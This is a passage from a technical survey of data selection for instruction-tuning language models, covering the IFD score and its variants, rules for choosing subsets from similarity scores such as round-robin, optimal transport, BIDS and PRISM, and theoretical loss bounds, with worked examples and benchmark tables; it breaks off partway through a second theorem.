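The numerator of the Instruction-Following Difficulty ratio is the ordinary training loss on the response, given the instruction. The denominator is the loss on the same response without the instruction, when the model predicts each token only from the response tokens before it. A low ratio means the instruction makes the response much easier to predict, so the model already knows how to use it. If the instruction hardly helps, the ratio is high, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model has something to learn.

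Li and colleagues first train the model briefly to follow instructions, because the numerator means little if a model does not yet treat instructions as instructions. They group the instructions into 100 clusters by the base model's internal states, take ten examples from each, and train on these 1,000 examples for one epoch. The briefly trained model then scores the whole pool. Finally, they discard every example with a score above 1 and train the final model on the highest-scoring examples that remain.

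Suppose three responses each have a loss of 2.0 alone, and losses of 1.2, 1.8 and 2.1 given their instructions. Their IFD scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05. The method ranks the second response highest and discards the third, whereas selection by highest raw loss would favour the third. The score also corrects for unusual wording. A response in archaic English might have a loss of 4.0 alone and 2.4 given its instruction. Its raw loss is higher than the other three, but its IFD is only 0.6 because the instruction makes the response much easier to predict.

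The cut-off is used because extra context should normally make text easier to predict. If the instruction raises the loss on a response, Li and colleagues conclude that the response probably doesn't belong to it. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for the hardware language Verilog, recommends the cut-off because it follows from the definition of the score and needs no tuning. The cut-off is a weak filter, though, because a mismatched response can also score just under 1 and so rank near the top.

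The brief training helps, but the method can work without it. Li and colleagues found that training on 100 examples was little better than none, 300 gave a distinct improvement, and 500 added nothing further. How they chose the 1,000 examples for this stage mattered little, and even with random ones, the final model beat the one trained on all of Alpaca. For Llama 2, they skipped this stage and scored the pool with the pretrained model, using a suitable prompt.

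### Loss ratios and perplexity ratios

Later papers often define IFD with a different formula. *Superfiltering*, by largely the same researchers, uses a ratio of perplexities, as do *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025), *QAQ* (Lei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026). *Quality over Quantity* keeps the ratio of losses, as do Ivison and colleagues, who tested IFD on seven tasks.

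Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, the newer formula depends on the difference between the two losses:

$$\frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)} = e^{\,\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y)}$$

The loss ratio and the perplexity ratio exceed 1 in the same cases, so the cut-off discards the same examples, but the two can rank the rest differently. Suppose one response has a loss of 2.0 alone and 1.8 given its instruction, and another has losses of 0.5 and 0.4. The first ranks higher by loss ratio (0.90 against 0.80), while the second ranks higher by perplexity ratio (0.90 against 0.82).

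The perplexity version favours responses that are easy to predict even without the instruction. If a response has a loss of 0.5 without the instruction, adding the instruction can lower that loss by at most 0.5, so the perplexity ratio cannot fall below 0.61 however much the instruction helps. The loss ratio has no such floor. None of these papers compares the two formulas directly, so it is unclear how much the choice affects the trained model, and results for one version may not hold for the other.

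### The original tests

Li and colleagues first tested IFD on LLaMA 7B, comparing models trained on IFD-selected data with models trained on the full pool. GPT-4 rated both models' answers to about 1,000 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders because judge models tend to favour one position. It scored the models trained on 5% of Alpaca or 10% of WizardLM higher than those trained on the full datasets.

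Three people also compared answers to 100 of the prompts and decided by majority vote. For Alpaca, the model trained on selected data had a clear advantage, with 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses. For WizardLM, it had 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The benchmark results were less favourable. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for the full pool and the second is for the selected subset. ARC contains science questions from school exams, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

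| Model and pool | Selected | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, Alpaca | 5% | 42.65 → 53.92 | 76.91 → 79.49 | 41.73 → 36.51 | 39.55 → 38.33 | 26.46 → 34.74 |
| LLaMA 7B, WizardLM | 10% | 53.07 → 52.90 | 77.44 → 78.95 | 37.75 → 33.08 | 42.90 → 41.41 | 61.99 → 61.44 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 5% | 54.35 → 57.94 | 78.65 → 80.37 | 47.02 → 44.19 | 40.98 → 40.62 | 27.75 → 36.78 |
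| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 5% | 57.59 → 62.37 | 81.98 → 84.00 | 54.05 → 55.65 | 41.49 → 42.82 | 35.00 → 46.82 |

With Alpaca, selection improved the open-ended answers that AlpacaEval tests. With WizardLM, the selected subset did worse on four of the five measures, though mostly by small margins. The 11-point rise on ARC in the first row probably overstates the benefit, because the baseline there is the Alpaca model its developers released. The gains in the two Llama 2 rows are 3.6 and 4.8 points.

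MMLU scores fell in all three tests of 7-billion-parameter models and rose only for the 13-billion-parameter model. The drop shrank as the subset grew. When Llama 2 7B trained on 10% of Alpaca, it scored 46.64 on MMLU, almost the same as with the full pool. A very small subset may leave out material that helps a weaker model answer multiple-choice questions. Stronger base models seem less affected. Han and Huang found that Llama 3.1 8B improved on MMLU when it trained on the 10% of either pool with the highest IFD scores.

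Further comparisons supported the IFD score. Models trained on the lowest-IFD examples did worst, and those trained on the examples with the highest raw loss fell well short of the full-data model. Models trained on random subsets also did worse than the full-data model, although other groups have since had mixed results when comparing IFD with random selection.

### What high scores favour

Li and colleagues compared the main verbs and their objects in Alpaca's highest- and lowest-scoring instructions. In the top 5%, the most common pairs were "write story" (119 examples), "generate story" (98), "generate list" (66) and "explain concept" (48). In the bottom 5%, they were "rewrite sentence" (155), "edit sentence" (89), "change sentence" (37) and "classify sentence" (36). Requests to write, generate or create a story make up about a tenth of the top 5%.

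Li and colleagues see this as evidence that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding, but a simpler explanation is that the score measures how open-ended a request is, and an open-ended request need not be difficult for the model. An instruction to correct a sentence contains nearly all the words of the response, so the loss drops almost to zero, whereas an instruction to write a story gives very little information about which words will follow.

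Length adds to the effect, because once a story is under way, the model can predict most of it from the preceding sentences, with or without the instruction. Suppose two instructions each lower the total loss on their responses by 15, and both responses have an average loss of 2.0 per token without the instruction. If the first response has 10 tokens, its average loss falls to 0.5 and its IFD is 0.25. If the second has 300 tokens, its average loss falls to 1.95 and its IFD is 0.975. Both instructions helped equally, but the longer response ranks far higher. The perplexity version has the same bias, with scores of 0.22 and 0.95.

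The results show signs of this. Fu and colleagues included a baseline that selects the longest responses. When they selected 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with GPT-4's answers, this baseline almost matched IFD on the average of eight benchmarks. The scores were 46.8 and 46.9 with Llama 3.1 8B, and 56.9 and 56.8 with Qwen2.5 7B.

Judge models also tend to prefer longer answers, which may inflate the scores of methods that select long responses. AlpacaEval's newer version reports a second win rate that corrects for length. In Han and Huang's experiments with WizardLM, Llama 3.1 8B had a higher uncorrected win rate when trained on the IFD subset than on the full pool (6.34 versus 6.02), but a lower corrected one (12.82 versus 14.75). Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. But with Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca-GPT4, both win rates rose, so length does not explain all of IFD's success.

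The preference for open-ended requests matters most in mixed pools, where selecting by IFD in effect favours some kinds of task over others. In a pool with only one kind of task, the score compares examples of that same task. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies IFD to such a pool, even though "translate sentence" was among the most common requests in the bottom 5% of Alpaca by IFD. The paper uses IFD instead of separate ratings of complexity and quality partly because those ratings are less able to distinguish examples within a single task.

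### Superfiltering: scores from a small model

Scoring a large pool with the model that will be trained on it takes time. *Superfiltering* instead scores with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, without briefly training it first. GPT-2 scored Alpaca in 8 minutes, compared with 161 minutes for Llama 2 7B.

The case for such a small proxy model is that it ranks examples in a similar order to the large one. Perplexities differ greatly between models, but IFD divides the perplexity of the response given the instruction by its perplexity without the instruction, which removes much of the difference. The rank correlation between the IFD scores of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B was 0.68 on Alpaca, 0.79 on Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.80 on WizardLM.

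Two models' scores can correlate highly across the whole pool even when their top-ranked examples mostly differ. When GPT-2 and Llama 2 each selected 5% of Alpaca, Llama 2 chose only 28% of the examples that GPT-2 chose, though this was well above the 5% expected by chance. When each selected 15%, the overlap was 49%.

The data GPT-2 selected was still useful. Llama 2 7B trained on the 5% of Alpaca that GPT-2 selected had a winning score of 1.133 against the model trained on the full dataset, and human judges gave it 50 wins, 18 ties and 32 losses. On Alpaca-GPT4, which has better responses, the advantage nearly disappeared. The winning score was 1.014, and human judges gave the model 49 wins and 46 losses.

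Selecting with Llama 2 7B itself gave a better result, with a winning score of 1.303 on Alpaca. In direct comparisons, the model trained on GPT-2's selections lost to the one trained on Llama 2's more often than it won, at all three budgets tested. Larger proxies did not reliably close the gap. At a 5% budget, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL had a lower winning score (1.064) than the smallest GPT-2. This suggests that IFD partly measures something specific to the model being trained, as its inventors intended, and that a proxy captures only what models share.

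*Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion about proxies. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on hard examples chosen by a 350-million-parameter model performed at least as well as one trained on the full dataset.

Fu and colleagues, like Han and Huang, use the label "IFD" for Superfiltering in their experiments, so both papers compare their new methods with the weaker version of the score.

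### T-SHIRT: informative tokens and nearby examples

Fu and colleagues start from two weaknesses of IFD. The first is that it gives every token in the response equal weight. They define $\Delta_t$ as the amount by which the instruction raises the log-probability of token $t$, which turns the perplexity version of IFD into

$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\right)$$

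For many tokens, $\Delta_t$ is close to zero. If a response has already mentioned a famous scientist called Albert, the model will predict "Einstein" whatever the instruction was. In Alpaca-GPT4, the log-probability changes by 0.01 or less for about 22% of response tokens with GPT-2, and about 28% with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Such tokens push the score towards 1, so a response can look difficult because the instruction has little effect on most of its tokens.

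T-SHIRT therefore ranks all the response tokens in the dataset by the absolute value of $\Delta_t$ and averages over only the top 50% or 75%. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the instruction raises the log-probability of ten of them by 1.0 each and leaves the rest unchanged. Its IFD is $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.90. If the new score ignores the 90 unchanged tokens, it is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Another response, in which every token's log-probability rises by 0.1, also has an IFD of 0.90, but its T-SHIRT score is still 0.90 as long as its tokens are included in the average. T-SHIRT therefore ranks the second response well above the first, although their IFD is the same.

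The second weakness is that the scores are unstable. One instruction in Alpaca-GPT4 asks for the average of four numbers, and replacing "average" with "mean" made its score drop sharply. To find examples whose scores are more reliable, T-SHIRT makes 30 copies of each example, adds small random changes to the vectors that represent the words, and scores each copy. It first keeps the examples whose copies have the highest average score, twice as many as the budget allows. From these it selects the half whose copies' scores vary least.

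It is unclear how much this instability matters for the pool as a whole. When Lei and colleagues changed the template that marks the instruction and response, the new IFD ranking correlated with the old one at 0.957, so individual scores may change while the overall order remains stable. But when Fu and colleagues reversed the last step and kept the examples whose copies varied most, the average benchmark score fell by 2.3 to 4.9 points.

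T-SHIRT improved slightly on IFD. With 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, its average over eight benchmarks was 0.4 to 0.8 points higher, depending on the model and the share of tokens kept. On six of those benchmarks, either of its two changes to IFD gave most of the improvement alone, and combining them scored at most 0.13 points higher than the better change alone. When Fu and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from a filtered Magpie pool of 300,000, T-SHIRT scored 0.25 points higher than IFD on the same six benchmarks.

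The lead over random selection was much larger, but in one case most of it came from a single benchmark. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 57.6 with T-SHIRT and 49.7 with a random subset. GSM8K, where the scores were 86.8 and 33.1, accounts for 6.7 points of that 7.9-point difference. Training on the full pool gave 77.1 on GSM8K, so the random subset's low score looks like the result of a failed training run or an answer-format problem rather than a typical effect of random data.

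### Weighted in-context influence

IFD measures how hard an example is for a model, rather than how much it would help the model with other examples. Han and Huang measure this helpfulness directly through in-context learning, in which a model sees a worked example in its prompt and imitates it without any training. They assume that an example that helps in the prompt will also help in training.

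For each candidate, they first assemble a set of related test examples, or probes. They find the instructions most similar to the candidate's, sort them into clusters, and take the most complex one from each cluster according to a separate scoring model. They then compute each probe's IFD with and without the candidate as a demonstration in the prompt. The influence of candidate $a$ on probe $b$ is the fall in the probe's difficulty:

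$$\text{ICI}_{a \to b} = \text{IFD}(y_b \mid x_b) - \text{IFD}(y_b \mid a, x_b)$$

If a probe's IFD falls from 0.90 to 0.82, the influence is 0.08. The final score is a weighted average over the probes, with more weight on those less similar to the candidate. A probe whose instruction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the candidate's gets a weight of 0.2, and one with a similarity of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.4. This favours candidates that help with more than their nearest neighbours. Han and Huang then select examples in rank order, skipping any that are too similar to one already in the subset.

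They compared this influence, before weighting, with difficulty and found positive rank correlations of 0.39 on Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.26 on WizardLM. These results contradict their abstract, which reports a negative correlation, meaning that harder examples would make worse demonstrations. The relationship is weakest among the top examples, where selection takes place. The 10% of examples with the highest IFD and the 10% with the highest influence shared 10.1% of their members on Alpaca-GPT4, almost exactly what chance would give, and 14.4% on WizardLM. A very difficult example is therefore about as likely as any other to be among the best demonstrations.

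Despite choosing such different examples, the two methods produced models of similar quality. With 10% of the pool, weighted in-context influence had a winning score of 1.215 on Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.198 for IFD. It was also slightly ahead in both tests with Mistral 7B, but behind on WizardLM with Llama 3.1 8B. None of the four gaps exceeded 0.02.

Even this small advantage may come from the variety of the subset. The winning score fell below that of IFD in all four tests when Han and Huang allowed similar examples into the subset, and did so again when they left out the clustering of probes. Their IFD baseline had no rule against similar examples, and they did not test whether adding one would improve it.

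Li, Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence in their method, which does not rely on a single reference response. It samples five answers to each instruction from the model and gives the example a high score when the answers spread widely in several directions. It then selects the highest-scoring examples within clusters of similar instructions. With 1,000 clusters, Llama 3 8B averaged 50.9 after training on 10,000 examples from Alpaca-GPT4, compared with 48.9 for IFD. With 200 clusters and the same example scores, it averaged 45.2.

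Han and Huang also tried their method on MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers, selecting 30% of it. They tested the resulting models on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA, and on the medical part of MMLU.

| Model | Training data | MedMCQA | MedQA | MMLU (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full | 40.53 | 44.22 | 71.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random 30% | 32.32 | 29.53 | 45.67 |
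| Llama 3.1 8B | Selected 30% | 39.63 | 46.03 | 65.33 |
| Mistral 7B | Full | 36.55 | 34.32 | 51.67 |
| Mistral 7B | Random 30% | 33.11 | 37.00 | 36.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Selected 30% | 37.05 | 39.54 | 50.00 |

The selected subset beat the random one in all six comparisons, sometimes by more than 15 points, and beat the full dataset in three. That is encouraging for a method developed on general requests, but the test did not include IFD or the untuned models. The missing untuned scores matter because tuning may have made the models worse. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the slightly older Llama 3 8B scored 49.0 on MedMCQA and 43.6 on MedQA without tuning. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the selected subset's lead over random data may have come from harming the models less.

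## Turning scores into a subset

Targeted selection scores every candidate in the pool against every target example. With 81 target examples and a pool of 200,000, this produces about 16 million scores, which a selection rule has to turn into one list of training examples. LESS ranks candidates by their best score on any target task and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Other rules can select very different subsets from the same scores.

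### Why the highest scores can make a poor subset

Suppose the target set contains a geometry problem and a translation exercise, and the subset can hold two of four candidate training examples. Each score measures the similarity between one candidate and one target example.

| Candidate | Geometry target | Translation target | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: find the area of a triangle | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
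| B: the same problem with other numbers | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| C: translate a proverb | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D: translate a menu | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Ranking by highest score selects A and B. Both are for the geometry target, so the subset contains nothing for the translation target. B is also nearly a copy of A and adds little. Ranking by average score selects the same two candidates, which average 0.50 each, against 0.40 for C and D.

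Round-robin selection, which Ivison and colleagues used, cycles through the target examples, adding the best remaining match for each. It adds A for the geometry target and D for the translation target. Every target example gets the same number of turns, however low its scores are, so one with no good match in the pool fills its share of the subset with poor matches. Round-robin selection also doesn't prevent duplication. With a budget of three, the geometry target's second turn would add B.

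### Nearest neighbours and near-duplicates

Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024), in *TSDS*, treat selection as a problem of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material between places at the lowest cost. Each of the $M$ target examples starts with a share $1/M$ of the probability and passes it on to candidates. Moving probability costs more the further apart the two examples are. On that basis alone, each target example would give everything to its single nearest candidate, so the method also penalises concentration:

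$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; (1-\alpha)\,G(w) + \alpha\,\frac{\text{cost}(w)}{C}, \qquad \text{cost}(w) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the probability assigned from target example $i$ to candidate $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. For each target example, the probabilities must sum to $1/M$ over all candidates. $G$ measures how far the resulting distribution is from uniform over the whole pool, $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims, and $C$ is a scaling constant.

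If $G$ is the largest single departure from an even spread, the solution divides each target example's probability equally among its $K$ nearest candidates, where $\alpha$ determines $K$. The method then draws training examples at random, in proportion to the total probability each candidate has received. With $K = 2$ in the example above, each of the four candidates has a probability of one quarter.

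Near-duplicates still cause trouble. If 100 of a target example's nearest neighbours are copies of one text, that text receives 100 times as much probability as any other neighbour. A second version of the method, KNN-KDE, therefore estimates how crowded the pool is around each candidate:

$$\rho_j = \sum_{x'} \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d(x_j, x')^2}{h^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the pool, including the candidate itself, and $h$ sets how close two examples must be to count as neighbours. A candidate with nothing nearby has a density of 1, and one with a single exact copy has a density of 2. Each candidate then counts as $1/\rho_j$ of an example. If A and B are practically identical, each counts as half, so together they count as one distinct neighbour. When Liu and colleagues duplicated 1% of the candidates up to 1,000 times, their method's performance held steady, while the baselines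 lost about two points.

They also compared KNN-KDE with LESS on the pool of 270,000 examples that Xia and colleagues had used, with both methods representing examples by their gradients. Averaged over Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on three tasks, KNN-KDE led by about 2 points with 0.5% of the pool, 1.6 with 1%, and 0.7 with 5%. Part of this lead may come from KNN-KDE drawing a fresh sample for each of four epochs, which let its models see up to four times as many different examples as those trained on a fixed LESS subset. On BBH, no selected subset improved Mistral 7B, which scored 56.5 untuned and at most 56.3 after training on one.

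When Nayak and colleagues tested these rules, they replaced the final random draw with a ranking and kept the candidates with the highest totals. This could undo some of the benefit of the density correction. If 100 copies share the probability of one example, a random draw picks that text about as often as any other neighbour. But each copy has a tiny total, so a ranking may leave out all of them.

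They also introduced a rule based on unbalanced optimal transport (UOT), which does not fix in advance how much probability each candidate receives. With their settings, it is a soft version of the nearest-neighbour rule. The probability a candidate receives from each target example falls exponentially with distance, so a candidate whose cosine similarity is 0.02 lower receives a little over a third as much. A candidate's total is summed over all the target examples, so being close to several of them raises its rank, whereas the highest-score rule counts only the closest one.

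### Tasks with larger scores

A rule that compares scores across tasks assumes that the scores are on the same scale. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the scale of influence scores differs between tasks. They used LESS to score UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning, mathematics and programming problems, against 50 target examples from each of seven benchmarks. MMLU had the highest average influence, although its general-knowledge questions have less in common with the pool than the other benchmarks' reasoning problems do. LESS therefore picked many examples mainly for their influence on MMLU. Even so, when trained on 10% of the pool, Llama 3 8B scored no better on MMLU with the LESS selection (64.7) than with random data (64.9).

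The length of the target responses may be part of the cause. Across six of the seven tasks, shorter responses were associated with higher influence (a correlation of −0.77), and MMLU's responses are the shortest. The cosine in LESS should remove the effect of gradient magnitude, but Dai and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens may also bias a gradient's direction. Response length cannot be the whole explanation, because they found no clear tendency for shorter responses to have higher influence within individual tasks.

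Their method, BIDS (Balanced and Influential Data Selection), first puts the scores on a common scale. For each target example, it subtracts the mean of that example's scores across the pool and divides by their standard deviation. In the example above, A's geometry score becomes 0.89 and D's translation score becomes 1.05, so D now ranks first and A second.

BIDS then builds the subset one example at a time. At each step it compares every remaining candidate $i$ with the average of the subset $S$ chosen so far, and adds the candidate with the largest advantage on any target example:

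$$\text{gain}(i) = \max_j \left( A_{ij} - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} A_{kj} \right)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of candidate $i$ for target example $j$. Once D is in the subset, the subset's average geometry score is −1.00. A exceeds that by 1.88, while C's largest advantage is 0.27, so A comes next. The third choice is B. Like round-robin, BIDS balances the target examples without checking whether two candidates are near-duplicates.

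The average scores over the seven benchmarks were:

| Training data | Llama 3 8B: 5% | 10% | 15% | Mistral 7B: 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| LESS rule | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 41.8 |
| BIDS, rescaling only | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 |

Both steps help a little. With Llama 3 8B, the LESS rule did worse than random selection at the two larger budgets, and BIDS did better at all three. Dai and colleagues noticed that as the subsets became more balanced, their highest average influence on any target fell while the models improved. This suggests that the influences of many similar examples do not simply add up.

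Much of BIDS's advantage over random selection comes from IFEval. With 15% of the pool, Llama 3 8B scored 3.8 points higher on IFEval when trained on data selected by BIDS than on random data, but averaged 0.2 points lower on the other six benchmarks. IFEval was also the least stable of the seven, and Dai and colleagues reported the median of three runs for it.

IFEval also accounts for the 15% BIDS subset's lead over the full pool. Llama 3 8B averaged 47.1 after four epochs on the subset and 46.9 after one epoch on all the data. The model trained on the subset was 5.9 points ahead on IFEval but behind on five of the other six benchmarks. The experiment saved no training, because the warmup for the influence scores ran for four epochs on the full pool.

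### Weighting the target examples

Rules can also combine the target examples before scoring any candidates. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (Ma, Shang and colleagues, 2025) averages the target examples into a single prototype and keeps the candidates most similar to it, so each candidate needs only one comparison.

An average of a geometry problem and a translation might resemble neither, but representing the examples with a sparse autoencoder reduces this risk. The autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal state into a very large number of features, of which only 192 are active for any token. If two target examples activate different features, their average contains both sets. Trained on 5% of a pool of one million examples, selected this way, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.8 on five benchmarks, compared with 54.7 for LESS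 and 52.7 for random data. The method differs from LESS in both its representation and its selection rule, so the comparison does not show whether averaging was a good choice.

A plain average treats all target examples as equally important. In Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, the weight of each one depends on how strongly the model already favours the wanted response. Each target example is a question $q$ with a wanted response $y^+$ and an unwanted one $y^-$. The weight is

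$$\pi_q = \frac{\bar p(y^+ \mid q)}{\bar p(y^+ \mid q) + \bar p(y^- \mid q)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the model's typical probability per token (the geometric mean), which keeps long responses from looking unlikely merely because they are long. If the model gives the wanted response 0.6 per token and the unwanted one 0.2, the weight is 0.75. With 0.1 and 0.4, it is 0.2. The weights enter the direction against which the method scores the pool:

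$$g_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \pi_q \left(\bar g_{q}^{+} - \bar g_{q}^{-}\right), \qquad \text{score}(z) = g_z^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{target}}$$

Here $Q$ is the target set, $\bar g_q^+$ and $\bar g_q^-$ are the loss gradients of the two responses, $g_z$ is the candidate's gradient, and $H$ is the Hessian from the older influence formula. Lin and colleagues argue that a small budget has more effect on behaviour the model is already close to, because that behaviour is easier to strengthen.

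One could equally argue that a model has most to learn where it prefers the wrong response, and the proof by Lin and colleagues does not rule this out. They show that, for a small update, their weights raise a certain reward at least as much as equal weights do. This follows from their choice of reward, the average of $-\log(1-\pi_q)$, whose gradient has exactly the weights $\pi_q$. If the reward were the average of $\log \pi_q$, which also rises as the model comes to prefer the wanted response, the same calculation would give the weights $1-\pi_q$, which favour the target examples that the model currently gets wrong.

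The experimental results are mixed. Lin and colleagues selected 5% of the pool that Xia and colleagues had used and averaged three runs. The table compares LESS with PRISM:

| Model | MMLU | BBH | TydiQA (F1) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.1 → 45.4 | 41.7 → 38.1 | 52.8 → 54.2 | 5.6 → 6.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 → 54.4 | 50.1 → 49.8 | 52.1 → 56.6 | 6.2 → 6.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.7 → 74.1 | 74.2 → 75.7 | 70.2 → 74.1 | 23.8 → 24.8 |
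| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.9 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 69.9 | 68.3 → 70.9 | 13.8 → 13.9 |

The gain on TydiQA is consistent. On MMLU and BBH, PRISM scored lower than LESS in half the cases, and with Llama 2 7B it did about as well as random selection on both.

Some of the gains may also come from the unwanted responses, which LESS does not use. IF-Guide, a baseline that contrasts wanted and unwanted responses without preference weights, came within 0.1 points of PRISM on TydiQA with Llama 3.1 and within 1.4 with Qwen3. Lin and colleagues removed the weights only when ranking harmful training examples for deletion, and the ranking became worse in all eight settings. This suggests that the weights help to find harmful data, but whether they help to select useful data remains unclear. The method also needs an unwanted response for every target example, which most target sets do not include.

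### Separating representations from selection rules

Studies of selection tend to change several things at once, so when one method does better, it is hard to know which part was responsible. Xia and colleagues scored examples by gradient similarity and kept the highest-scoring ones. Liu and colleagues changed both the distance measure and the selection rule, and Ivison and colleagues combined hidden states with round-robin selection on a different data pool.

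Nayak and colleagues varied the representation and the rule separately. They first compared three representations using round-robin selection: LESS gradients, RDS+ (a weighted average of the model's hidden states) and embeddings from GTR-T5, an off-the-shelf text encoder. They then kept the LESS gradients and compared five rules: highest score, round-robin, UOT, and the nearest-neighbour rule with and without the density correction. The main experiments omit some combinations, such as text embeddings with UOT.

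The tasks were BBH, GSM8K, TydiQA, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro. They selected 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000 taken from Tulu V2, a mixture of instruction datasets. They trained Llama 2 7B with three random seeds in each setting and drew three random subsets for comparison.

The representation with the lowest loss did not always give the best task performance. LESS had the lowest loss on the target set for all five tasks across the budgets, while RDS+ and the text embeddings sometimes had higher loss than random selection. But LESS gave the best task performance only on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro. RDS+ was best on GSM8K at every budget, and random selection was competitive on HumanEval at large budgets.

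This agrees with the experiment on tenths of the pool, where only gradient distance reliably predicted loss, but text embeddings mostly gave better performance in the closest tenth. Gradient distance also predicted performance fairly well across the whole pool, with a strong correlation on four tasks.

Round-robin selection tended to do best at small budgets, while UOT and the density-corrected nearest-neighbour rule did better at large ones. UOT also had the lowest loss on three of the five tasks. The highest-score rule lagged on three tasks and often had the highest loss at large budgets. The nearest-neighbour rules behaved much the same when Nayak and colleagues replaced cosine distance with the measure Liu and colleagues had used.

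The highest-score rule in these experiments differed slightly from the one in LESS. Xia and colleagues average the target gradients within each subtask before taking the maximum, whereas Nayak and colleagues treated every target example separately. For BBH, this means taking the maximum over 81 examples instead of 27 averages, so one unusual example can determine more of the subset. The result is therefore stronger evidence against taking the maximum over single examples than against LESS as published. But Dai and colleagues averaged within tasks, and their version of the rule was also weak when selecting for seven tasks at once.

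### A bound on the loss after selection

All of these rules try to choose a subset that lies close to the target set. Nayak and colleagues support this aim with two theorems that use the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the lowest cost of moving the probability of one set of examples onto another. The first theorem puts an upper limit on the test loss of a model trained on a subset $S$ of size $B$. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

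$$L_T(\theta_S) \le W_1(S, Q) + W_1(Q, T) + L_S(\theta_S) + \zeta\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{c'}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + \tilde\lambda, \qquad \zeta = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{B}} + \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{|Q|}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{|T|}}$$

where $Q$ is the target set, $T$ is the test set and $c'$ is any number below $\sqrt 2$. In words, the test loss is at most the sum of five quantities:

- the distance from the subset to the target set
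- the distance from the target set to the test set
- the training loss
- an allowance for the small size of the samples
- a term, $\tilde\lambda$, that is low only if some model trained on $B$ examples from the pool does well on all three sets

The proof applies a known result about transferring a model between datasets, first from the subset to the target set and then from the target set to the test set.

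Language-model training does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers losses of the form $|y - f_\theta(x)|^q$, a power of the gap between a correct value and a predicted one, as when a model predicts a price. The cross-entropy loss used to train language models does not have this form, although it is convex in the predicted probabilities, as the theorem requires. It is also unbounded, because it grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero. The proof also relies on a result that assumes the examples in each set are independent random draws, whereas a selection method uses the target set to choose the subset.

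The target sets, which had between 8 and 81 examples, are also far too small for the theorem to apply. It requires at least $N_0\,\delta^{-(d'+2)}$ target examples, where $N_0$ is an unspecified constant and $d'$ is larger than the dimension of the data. LESS represents each example with 8,192 numbers, so even at $\delta = 0.1$, which gives only 80% confidence, the theorem requires more than $10^{8194}N_0$ target examples.

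Even if we ignore that condition, the limit is too loose to be useful. For GSM8K, with 8 target examples and a budget of 500, the sample-size allowance alone is at least 1.4. For comparison, an average loss of 1 per token means that the model gives the correct token a typical probability of only 37%.

The theorem also doesn't prove that the closer of two subsets trains the better model. Moving a subset closer to the target set lowers the limit only if the other terms stay the same, and Nayak and colleagues point out that a close subset may be noisy or inconsistent, which raises its training loss. Lowering the limit also doesn't guarantee a lower loss. The theorem doesn't identify a representation in which distance is informative, either. Their experiments are better evidence on that question, and in them distances between hidden states or text embeddings often failed to predict the loss.

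### A bound on the advantage over random selection

The second theorem limits how much a model can gain from the subset $S^*$ closest to the target set, compared with a random subset of the same size:

$$L_T(\theta_{\text{random}}) - L_T(\theta_{S^*}) \le C_\star\!\left( C_d\,\Delta\, B^{-1/d} + \Delta\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{2B}} + W_1(D, Q) + W_1(S^*, Q) \right)$$

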